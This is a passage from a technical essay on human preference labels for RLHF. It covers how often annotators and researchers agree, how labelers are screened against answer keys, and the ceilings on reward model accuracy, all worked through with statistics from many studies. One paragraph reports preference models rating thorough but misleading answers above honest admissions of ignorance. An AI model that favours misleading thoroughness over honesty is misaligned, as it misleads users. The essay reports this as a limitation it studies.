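*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October 2026 study, asked people whether they preferred chatbot responses that drew on personal information about them. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and judged responses to their own past ChatGPT questions. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices:

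| Strength of the first preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The responses were meant for these participants, so nobody was better placed to know what they wanted, yet they failed to repeat their preference in nearly a third of cases. Some may have called a tie the second time, which wouldn't count as repeating it. The sample is also small, so the 68% repeat rate has a standard error of at least 5 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences is only about 1.4 standard errors. But that gap is in the direction we would expect if people waver most on close pairs.

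Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators weren't very consistent either. When they compared two responses directly, their choice matched the one implied by their own separate ratings 60% of the time, counting a tie as a third answer. Two different annotators making direct comparisons matched 59% of the time. If a tie counts as matching either choice, the rates are 88% and 81%. On these measures, people agreed with themselves only a little more often than with someone else, although the difference between rating and comparing probably explains some of their inconsistency with themselves.

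Neither study included researchers judging a task they had designed, and there seems to be no published figure for how often RLHF researchers repeat their own choices. Such a figure would help in interpreting the 73% from 2020. Two people with the same preferences and the same tendency to waver will agree with each other as often as they agree with their own earlier choices. If OpenAI's researchers repeated their own choices 73% of the time, wavering alone would explain all their disagreement. If they repeated them 90% of the time, wavering would explain 10 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 17 would reflect lasting differences between the researchers.

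By the same reasoning, two equally consistent researchers who agree with each other on 73% of comparisons must each repeat their own choices at least 73% of the time, provided that they waver independently. OpenAI's researchers were therefore probably more consistent in their own choices than the ten participants in the memory study, though the tasks were very different.

A person's standards can also drift over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and individual voters also became harsher. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, so people had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds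 about which model was better.

That result is reassuring for preference comparisons, where labelers only choose the better output. Stiennon and colleagues also checked for drift by including comparisons between a model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and found that their labelers' overall preference stayed roughly constant. However, both results are averages, which can hold steady even while individual choices flip back and forth.

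### Different standards

Stiennon and colleagues give an example of two summaries that divided their labelers. The summaries are of a Reddit post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridal party together. One summary covers both problems but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law, leaving out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

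Even if all seven had read carefully and noticed the same flaws, they would still have had to decide whether an inaccurate summary is worse than an incomplete one, and OpenAI's instructions gave only a rough order of importance. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the trade-off, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

Yeh and colleagues tried to count them. Their three lab members had a kappa of 0.46, using a version of the statistic for more than two people. The team then read the annotators' notes on the comparisons with low agreement and assigned each one a cause:

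| Cause of low agreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds, such as how harmful is too harmful | 37% |
| Different criteria, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question | 29% |
| Subjective requests, such as travel tips for an unknown person | 28% |
| Misinformation or irrelevant content in both responses | 4% |
| Mislabeling | 2% |

Different thresholds and criteria account for about two-thirds of these cases. The mislabeling category (2%) covered errors in Anthropic's original labels, so it doesn't measure the rate of oversights. A lab member who missed a false claim wouldn't have written a note about it, so the team could easily have put the resulting disagreement in another category.

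The three lab members worked in one place, while *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, ACL 2023) studied separate teams that each developed a standard. Six pairs of the paper's authors each acted as a research group. Every group started from the same one-sentence definitions and rated chatbot responses from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. The two members of each group rated 50 responses independently, discussed their differences in a 30-minute call and tried again, aiming for an average kappa of 0.7.

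Groups 1 and 2 rated the same 50 responses repeatedly until they reached the target, then did the same with a new set. Their agreement fell when they switched sets, but they reached the target faster the second time. Groups 3 to 6 received new responses after every discussion, and none of them reached 0.7. People's agreement on cases they have already discussed is therefore a poor guide to their agreement on new ones, which is another reason to treat the 95% from 2020 with care.

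The groups also developed different rules for labeling. On all three qualities, members of Groups 1 and 2 agreed more within their own group than with the other. For information content, Group 1 looked at how specific a response was, while Group 2 looked at its length and whether it was correct. Groups 3 and 6 counted new information in the response alone, while Groups 4 and 5 also considered what the other speaker had said. In one round, a member of Group 5 had kappas of only 0.01 to 0.09 with the four members of Groups 3 and 6, but 0.39 with a member of Group 4.

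Lee and colleagues then gave each group's written guidelines to crowdworkers. These are the average kappas for Groups 3 to 6:

| Quality rated | Two crowdworkers with the same guidelines | Two crowdworkers with different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Humanlikeness | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The guidelines affected agreement least for appropriateness, which every group understood as whether the response made sense in context. For the other two qualities, raters agreed partly because they were following the same group's guidelines.

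These differences could change a study's conclusions. The responses came from people and nine versions of chatbot models. Of these ten sources, GPT-3 tied for the lowest average information content in Group 3's ratings but had the highest in Group 4's. Both groups' definitions of "information content" are reasonable, but a developer who trained a model on one group's ratings would reward responses that the other group would mark down.

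High agreement within Group 3 would not have revealed this, because agreement is evidence of reliability, not validity. Lee and colleagues cite a more extreme case from *SummEval*, a 2021 study of summarization. Crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with one another and experts agreed closely, but the two groups' ratings were uncorrelated.

The study used ratings of separate qualities rather than preference comparisons, and its short definitions left more room for interpretation than OpenAI's instructions did. Still, OpenAI's 73% agreement came from a single team that had discussed its disagreements and written its instructions together. If those discussions had taught everyone to overvalue brevity, for example, the researchers would have agreed just as often. Researchers from another company, using their own idea of a good summary, might reveal that bias by disagreeing, unless they shared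 it.

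## Can researchers' labels serve as the standard for labelers?

Researchers' labels are good enough to catch careless labelers, and a team needs them to show labelers what it considers a good output. But if the team tests labelers against one researcher's choices on ordinary comparisons, it could reject people who judge as well as that researcher's colleagues.

### How developers have used researchers' labels

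To screen applicants for labeling work on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the applicants' labels with their own in two tests. In one, applicants ranked several outputs for the same prompt. In the other, they flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political content. Each test had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. Applicants also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choices subjectively, so they could still have hired someone who scored below a cutoff.

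Meta's test for *Llama 2* (2023) had a higher cutoff. Annotators graded or ranked answers in 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 (87%). Meta had first collected responses from several team members, but it doesn't explain in its description of the test how it combined them.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues trained a model at Peking University using separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Applicants for the labeling work needed 90% accuracy against the researchers' answer key, and 70 of about 200 passed. After hiring, the researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they sampled. Two researchers had to approve any rejection.

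When the team asked for one overall preference instead, the average approval rate fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Agreement among crowdworkers was also lower, at 62%, compared with 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. To give a single preference, a labeler has to decide how much harm a helpful answer can excuse, and people decide this differently. If labelers answer separate questions, someone else has to make that decision. In *Safe RLHF*, the researchers made it when they set a limit on harm for the training algorithm.

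The 90% is probably not an ordinary agreement rate. If two crowdworkers each differ from a researcher on only 10% of the same comparisons, they must match each other on at least 80%. These crowdworkers matched each other less than 70% of the time. The researchers may have been approving labels they could already see, and a person might accept either choice when the two responses are close. The labeling company had also reviewed the work first. And a batch was accepted only if it met the 90% condition, so all the accepted data would meet it.

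In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used researchers' labels to decide which of a labeler's judgments to trust most. For each labeler, they found the point on a nine-point confidence scale above which they expected the labeler to agree with researchers 80% of the time on average. To choose the best reward model, they tested candidates only on labels above these thresholds; they didn't use 80% as a pass mark for labelers. The 80% is higher than the researchers' 73% agreement with one another, probably because people are more confident about easier comparisons.

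It is unclear how widely developers still use such tests. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

### Would a second researcher pass?

Suppose a test has 100 comparisons, one researcher supplies all the answers, and applicants must match at least 75. If a second researcher agrees with the first 73% of the time, as in 2020, that researcher will pass only about 37% of the time. The table gives the chance of passing for tests of different lengths, all with a 75% cutoff:

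| Long-run agreement with the answer key | 20 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 400 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 73%, like a second researcher in 2020 | 54% | 37% | 20% |
| 77%, like a labeler in 2020 | 70% | 73% | 84% |

A longer test reduces the effect of luck, which normally makes it fairer. But it makes the second researcher more likely to fail, because 73% is just below the cutoff.

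Ouyang and colleagues didn't publish how many screening comparisons they used for InstructGPT or how often researchers agreed on them, so the calculation only illustrates the problem. If they chose clearer comparisons than the pairs of summaries from 2020, a colleague might have passed easily. Someone with a 73% agreement rate would pass Meta's 31-question test for Llama 2 only about 5% of the time, so either its questions were clearer or some of Meta's own staff would have failed. A team can check whether its own researchers would pass by giving the test to a second researcher before using it on applicants.

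### Skill and likeness

A labeler can score well on such a test by being skilled or by having the same taste as the person who wrote the answers. Suppose one comparison in five depends on whether a short summary is better than a fuller one, and the researcher always picks the short one. Two applicants each match the researcher on 80% of the other comparisons. The applicant who also always prefers short summaries will agree with the answer key 84% of the time, and the one who always prefers fuller summaries will agree 64% of the time. On a test of 100 comparisons with a 75% cutoff, the first will pass about 99% of the time and the second about 1%, though they are equally good at the other comparisons.

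If the whole team wants short summaries, the test is working as it should. If only that researcher wants them, the team is hiring for one person's taste, and the reward model will learn that taste from thousands of labels. Dai and colleagues didn't require 100% agreement, partly because it was unrealistic and expensive, but also because it could add the researchers' own biases to the data.

The risk is greater for sensitive text. An applicant may flag an insult to their own cultural group that the researchers missed, and lose points for it. InstructGPT's soft cutoffs and its question about cultural groups still allowed the researchers to hire such a person.

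### Building a better answer key

The right remedy depends on why researchers disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by problems such as inattention or unclear guidelines (noise) from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences (signal). A team should try to remove noise from its answer key, but it may want to keep a record of signal.

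Having three researchers judge every comparison and using the majority choice could give a better standard, but how much better depends on why researchers disagree. If they make independent mistakes, as in the common-truth model, a 73% agreement rate means that each is right 84% of the time and a majority of three is right 93% of the time. Another researcher would then match the majority on 79% of comparisons. But researchers would also agree 73% of the time if they all made the same choice on 46% of comparisons and picked at random on the other 54%. In that case, a majority of three would be no better than one researcher.

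A team can also keep only the comparisons on which two researchers agree. The resulting gain in agreement doesn't depend on why researchers disagree. With two options, three researchers either all agree or split two against one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. If pairs agree 73% of the time on average, all three must agree on 59.5% of comparisons. A third researcher will therefore match the first two on 59.5 / 73 = 82% of the comparisons they agree on.

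These are the resulting chances of passing a test of 100 comparisons with a 75% cutoff:

| Answer key | Another researcher's agreement with it | Chance that this researcher passes |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher's choices | 73% | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 79% | 88% |
| Majority of three, random picks on close calls | 73% | 37% |
| Only comparisons on which two researchers agree | 82% | 96% |

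A majority key discards the minority's view and treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous choice. Keeping only the comparisons on which researchers agree removes 27% of them in this example, mostly the ones that call for judgment. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models apply a user's remembered preferences only where they are appropriate, kept only items on which three annotators were unanimous. It dropped cases such as a distinctive formatting style in a formal message, which some annotators might find readable and others unsuitable.

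Leaving out the hard cases helps catch careless work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends test questions that have a near-certain answer and look like ordinary work. If careful people split evenly on a comparison, a labeler's answer doesn't show whether they thought about it or guessed. Suppose a team is willing to mistake a guesser for a careful labeler, or the reverse, at most about 5% of the time. It needs about 10 comparisons if careful labelers match the answer key 95% of the time, about 45 if they match it 73% of the time, and about 270 if they match it 60% of the time.

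In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to find clear comparisons. People who answered all of these correctly did better on the rest than people who missed at least one. The gap was larger than with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, hired only annotators who got at least 9 of 10 easy comparisons right, which someone guessing would do about 1% of the time. A test like this shows that a person is paying attention, but not whether they would weigh accuracy against completeness the way the team does.

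Unanimity doesn't make an answer objective, either. *Whose Gold?* found that when the two experts on a MultiPref comparison agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two pairs chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On MT-bench, the authors and the other judges chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous. This is weaker evidence, because groups were unanimous so often that many probably had only one vote. But the MultiPref result shows that a labeler who fails on a unanimous gold label can still agree with other careful people.

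Discussing labels before finalizing them can correct oversights, but it can also remove real distinctions. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labeled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half of them put certain sentences in a middle category, ableist but not anti-autistic. As a group, they labeled these sentences explicitly anti-autistic and stopped using the middle category. The group may have been right, but the final labels don't show that half its members had seen a difference.

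Discussion can also come after the test. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, required annotators to reach a matching coefficient of 0.7 with reference answers. When an annotator's score differed from the reference, a supervisor read the annotator's comments to judge how serious the difference was. This gives applicants credit for good reasons, though the supervisor's taste may affect which reasons count as good.

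The last option is to keep every researcher's answer and score labelers against the distribution. If seven of ten researchers prefer output A, a labeler who picks A scores 0.7 and one who picks B scores 0.3. Nobody can get full marks when researchers are split, so a fair pass mark has to be based on the researchers' own scores, which would average about 0.58 in this example (0.7² + 0.3²). A labeler who always guesses the majority answer would score 0.7, above the researchers' average, so this method rewards predicting the consensus. It also requires many researchers to judge each comparison.

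In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for language models that replace human judges. They point out that even a human wouldn't score perfectly against a majority label. Their test takes at least three human judgments of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than a set margin, which is 10% by default.

A team could test labelers the same way. Suppose three researchers have an average kappa of 0.46, equivalent to 73% agreement. Their disagreement, measured as 1 − kappa, is 0.54. A 10% rise would take it to about 0.59, which is a kappa of 0.41. Replacing one researcher with a labeler leaves one pair of researchers and creates two labeler-researcher pairs. The labeler can pass if those two pairs have an average kappa of about 0.38, or 69% agreement, given enough comparisons to rule out luck. This pass mark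 depends on how often the researchers agree with one another, whereas a fixed 75% may be above or below it. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass without matching a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing each group separately when its views matter.

### Why the researchers' judgment still matters

Researchers decide what the model is for, so how closely labelers match their judgment matters even where no answer is objectively correct. Similarly, a newspaper's editor decides whether reporters write "per cent" or "percent", and a reporter who ignores that decision is doing the job badly even though neither spelling is objectively right. The 2019 summaries, which labelers liked and researchers didn't, show what can happen when labelers aren't held closely enough to researchers' judgment.

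This argument supports using the team's shared standard rather than one researcher's opinion. When two researchers disagree about whether a short summary is better than a full one, the team hasn't decided what it wants, and it shouldn't fail an applicant for giving either answer. It could settle the question and add the decision to the instructions, or leave such cases out of the test.

Agreement with researchers may also matter less than argued. When Stiennon and colleagues left out workers who agreed with researchers less often, the reward model didn't improve. Removing low-confidence labels made it less accurate, even though those labels were less useful than confident ones.

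This is probably because noisy labels still contain information. If mistakes are random, a label's value for training is roughly proportional to the square of its kappa. A label from someone who agrees with researchers 65% of the time (a kappa of 0.30) is then worth about a third as much as one from someone who agrees 77% of the time (0.54). Throwing out the weaker labels loses information unless the team replaces them with better ones. A similar effect may explain how Anthropic trained a useful assistant without selecting crowdworkers for agreement with its researchers.

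The 2020 result doesn't show that screening is useless. The team had already trained its labelers and fired the weakest, so those who remained may not have differed much. The team also seems to have measured the reward model's accuracy against labelers' own choices, so the test could have missed a habit most of them shared.

The case for using researchers' labels as the standard is strongest when labelers share a habit, because collecting more labels from them doesn't remove it. A team should therefore look at which comparisons a labeler and the researchers disagree on, as well as how many. A labeler who agrees with researchers 70% of the time may be worth keeping if the disagreements follow no pattern. A labeler who agrees 80% of the time still needs correcting if nearly all the disagreements come from picking the summary that copies more of the post.

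## Do these rates limit how accurate a reward model can be?

Agreement rates also affect how developers judge a finished reward model. If people agree on 73% of comparisons between two options, a model's highest possible accuracy at predicting their choices is somewhere between 73% and 84%. People often argue that the limit is 73%, but that is only the low end of the range. The limit can be above 84% if the test labels are majority votes.

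*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* applies this argument to its own data. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with three judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. The team's model wrote a scoring rubric for each research question, and a second model scored both reports against it. The report the experts preferred got the higher score in 65.68% of test pairs. The paper concludes that this closes most of the gap to the upper bound, and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

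Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same assumption in research papers, university lectures and textbook slides, even though an earlier review had listed 20 systems whose performance beat the agreement between annotators. To show how this happens, they simulated two annotators who answered yes or no at random, with a probability that depended on the item. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.35, while they agreed with each other at 0.16. The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer, while each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one.

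The two simulated annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation also describes one person labeling everything twice. How often people agree with their own earlier choices therefore doesn't limit how accurate a reward model can be either.

### The range for the ceiling

Suppose a share q of raters would prefer output A in a particular pair. Two raters chosen at random both pick A with probability q² and both pick B with probability (1 − q)²:

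agreement on the pair = q² + (1 − q)²

A model that doesn't know which rater it is predicting does best by always choosing the more popular output. Its accuracy is then m, the larger of the two shares:

best accuracy on the pair = m = max(q, 1 − q)

If 80% of raters prefer A, two raters agree 68% of the time, but a model that always chooses A matches a rater's label 80% of the time.

The lower bound comes from subtracting agreement from accuracy:

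m − [m² + (1 − m)²] = (1 − m)(2m − 1)

Since m is between 0.5 and 1, neither factor can be negative. For every pair, the best accuracy is therefore at least as high as the agreement rate, so the same is true on average.

For the upper bound, the agreement formula rearranges to 2 × agreement − 1 = (2m − 1)², which gives:

m = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so if average agreement is A, the ceiling on accuracy can't exceed (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. The ceiling is between 73% and 84% for 73% agreement, and between 71.4% and 83% for 71.4% agreement.

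The ceiling is lowest when raters either all agree on a pair or split evenly. At 73% agreement, they would all agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. The best model would also be right 73% of the time, because it could only guess on the evenly split pairs. The ceiling is highest when all pairs are equally hard. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, two raters still agree 73% of the time, but a model that always makes the popular choice is right 84% of the time. The common-truth model describes this second case.

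These formulas assume a large pool of raters. The limit is slightly higher for two researchers who agree on 73% of pairs and would each always label the same pair the same way. A model could match both researchers on the 73% and one of them on each remaining pair, for an average accuracy of 86.5%. If it also knew which researcher was judging, it could in principle match that researcher's label every time.

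### Accuracy against a majority label

The rubric model's test labels were majority votes of at least three experts, which are easier to predict than one expert's choices. If 84% of raters prefer A, a majority of three will prefer it 93% of the time. A majority vote doesn't make coin flips any easier to predict, so only the top of the range rises:

| Average agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest ceiling, one rater's choice | Highest ceiling, majority of three |
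|---|---|---|---|
| 66.9% | 66.9% | 79% | 89% |
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 83% | 92% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% | 93% |

The highest accuracy the rubric model could reach was therefore somewhere between 71.4% and 92%. It scored 65.68%, which is 73% of the way from chance (50%) to the lower figure and 37% of the way from chance to the higher one.

The true ceiling is probably well inside that range. Agreement varied by topic, from a kappa of 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation, so the pairs weren't all equally hard. The team had also kept only the two best reports for each question, which may have produced many pairs where the choice was close to random. But the published data doesn't show that the model had closed most of the gap.

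### Where in the range is the ceiling?

*TripScore* (2025), which develops a reward for travel-planning models, starts from almost the same agreement rate, 71.7%, but calculates a ceiling of 83.9% using a version of the common-truth model with three possible answers. The two ceilings differ by 12 points mainly because the papers assume opposite extremes.

As a check, TripScore used its model to predict how often all three annotators would agree, and the prediction of 59.2% was close to the observed 59.0%. But the check is weak evidence for the higher ceiling, because a model in which annotators are certain about some items and pick randomly between two of the three answers on the rest would give 57.5%.

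When there are only two answers, three raters per pair aren't enough to determine the accuracy ceiling, because the pairwise agreement rate already fixes the share of unanimous pairs. A fourth rater helps a little. At 73% pairwise agreement, four raters would be unanimous on 53% of pairs in the coin-flip case and 50% in the equally hard case. With 22 raters, the figures would be 46% and 2%.

A few comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 summarization data do have that many judgments. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) give two examples in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators split 11 to 11 on summaries of a post about a road trip, while all 22 chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. An annotator's choice is therefore close to a coin flip on some comparisons and nearly certain on others, but two examples don't show how common each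 kind is.

Estimating the ceiling from a few raters is also prone to bias. The simplest method treats the winning option's share of the votes as its true share, which tends to overstate it. If three raters chose between two options by flipping coins, the winning option's share would average 75%, even though each option's true share is 50%. On the experts' votes in the rubric study, this method gives a ceiling of 86%, above the 83% maximum for predicting one expert.

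Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, ran into this problem with emotion labels for texts. The main dataset had about 3.4 annotators per text. Depending on the method, the estimated share of a classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

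A safer approach is to predict each rater's judgments from those of the others. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a psychology study, does this to get a lower bound on its ceiling, predicting each participant's judgments from the average of the other participants' judgments. For the upper bound, it includes the participant's own judgments in the average.

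### How reward models compare with people

Stiennon and colleagues made a similar leave-one-out comparison in 2020. They combined the choices of at least three labelers and measured how often the result matched a researcher or another labeler. They also tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model. Each row uses pairs of summaries from a single model:

| Choice to predict | Summaries | One other person from the same group | Several labelers combined | Reward model |
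|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's | Reddit, 1.3-billion-parameter model | 73% | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| A labeler's | Reddit, 1.3-billion-parameter model | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| A labeler's | Reddit, 6.7-billion-parameter model | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| A labeler's | Reddit, same size, after human feedback | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| A labeler's | News articles | 66.9% | 74.5% | 66.5% |

In every row, combined labelers predicted a person's choice better than one other person did. The difference is more than two standard errors in the first two rows, which is fairly good evidence that a reward model's maximum possible accuracy there is higher than the agreement rate.

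The reward model did about as well as one other person. It was ahead in three rows and behind in two, never by more than one standard error, so the 78.0% isn't good evidence that it predicted researchers better than a colleague would. On news, the paper points out that 66.5% nearly matches the 66.9% agreement between labelers. This is a good result for a model trained only on Reddit summaries, but the highest possible accuracy on news could be as high as 79%.

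The reward model also trailed the combined labelers in every row, by 3 to 8 points. Each gap alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the model could have been more accurate. The gains from scale suggest this too, since doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

The same reward model's measured accuracy depended on which labels it was tested against. On news summaries, it matched one labeler 66.5% of the time and the combined labelers 80.0% of the time. The 80.0% figure seems to come from only about 40 comparisons and has a standard error of 6 percentage points.

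In Bai and colleagues' 2022 project at Anthropic, the researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time and with the largest preference model slightly more often. The model was trained on crowdworkers' choices, and training probably averaged out some of the random ones. The text gives no figure for agreement between researchers, so this result doesn't show that the model exceeded it.

Anthropic's preference models also did well on a separate set of comparisons that its researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They reached 86%, while people averaged 75% in another group's test. But in three cases a model was confidently wrong, each time scoring a thorough but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The model may have learned this from crowdworkers, who weren't expected to check facts.

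Two later projects tested other automatic judges. In *HREF*, four annotators judged each of 1,752 comparisons, and one annotator matched the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time. The best automatic method reached 69.4%, but that figure is probably inflated because the team chose the best technique for each type of task using the same data. A single language model given a human-written reference answer still reached 67.9%.

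*DualEval* (2026), a method for ranking language models, tested two reward models on human preferences, leaving out ties. The better one was right on 87.5% of 120 mathematics comparisons, but on 72% to 74% in the other three categories. There is no agreement rate between people for these comparisons, but we can use the upper bound to calculate the lowest rate that would make 87.5% accuracy possible. Two people would have to agree at least (1 + 0.75²) / 2 = 78% of the time. This minimum is approximate because it is based on only 120 comparisons.

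### Disagreement in the training data

A reward model can be more accurate than its training labels if the errors in those labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 80.4%. When all the labels were random, accuracy fell to 53.2%, about the same as guessing.

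*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used noisier labels. The team generated 300,000 labels with the standard formula for training reward models, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless version. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The team suspects that noisy labels just require more comparisons. Neither experiment tested the effect of a habit that most labelers share.

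Real disagreement is concentrated in close pairs rather than spread at random. Gooding and Mansoor tested how this affects a reward model. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from OpenAI's 2020 data, using only comparisons that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a balanced range, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 other comparisons.

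The balanced set produced the most accurate model. The low-agreement set produced clearly the worst, which isn't surprising, because nearly random labels carry almost no information about which summary is better. Gooding and Mansoor argue that the balanced set did best because people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and a model that sees only such pairs may learn superficial differences.

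They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. These are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
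| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The balanced set was best for coherence and relevance, but the high-agreement set was much better for factual consistency. People may agree readily once they spot an invented fact, so high-agreement pairs could be a good source of examples of this error.

The balanced set's lead in accuracy may be partly due to the test set, a random sample that also contained a range of agreement. The study covers only summarization, and its random set was similar to the balanced one. Still, the result is a reason not to train only on comparisons where everyone agrees, since filtering that way would raise a dataset's agreement rate but might make the reward model worse.
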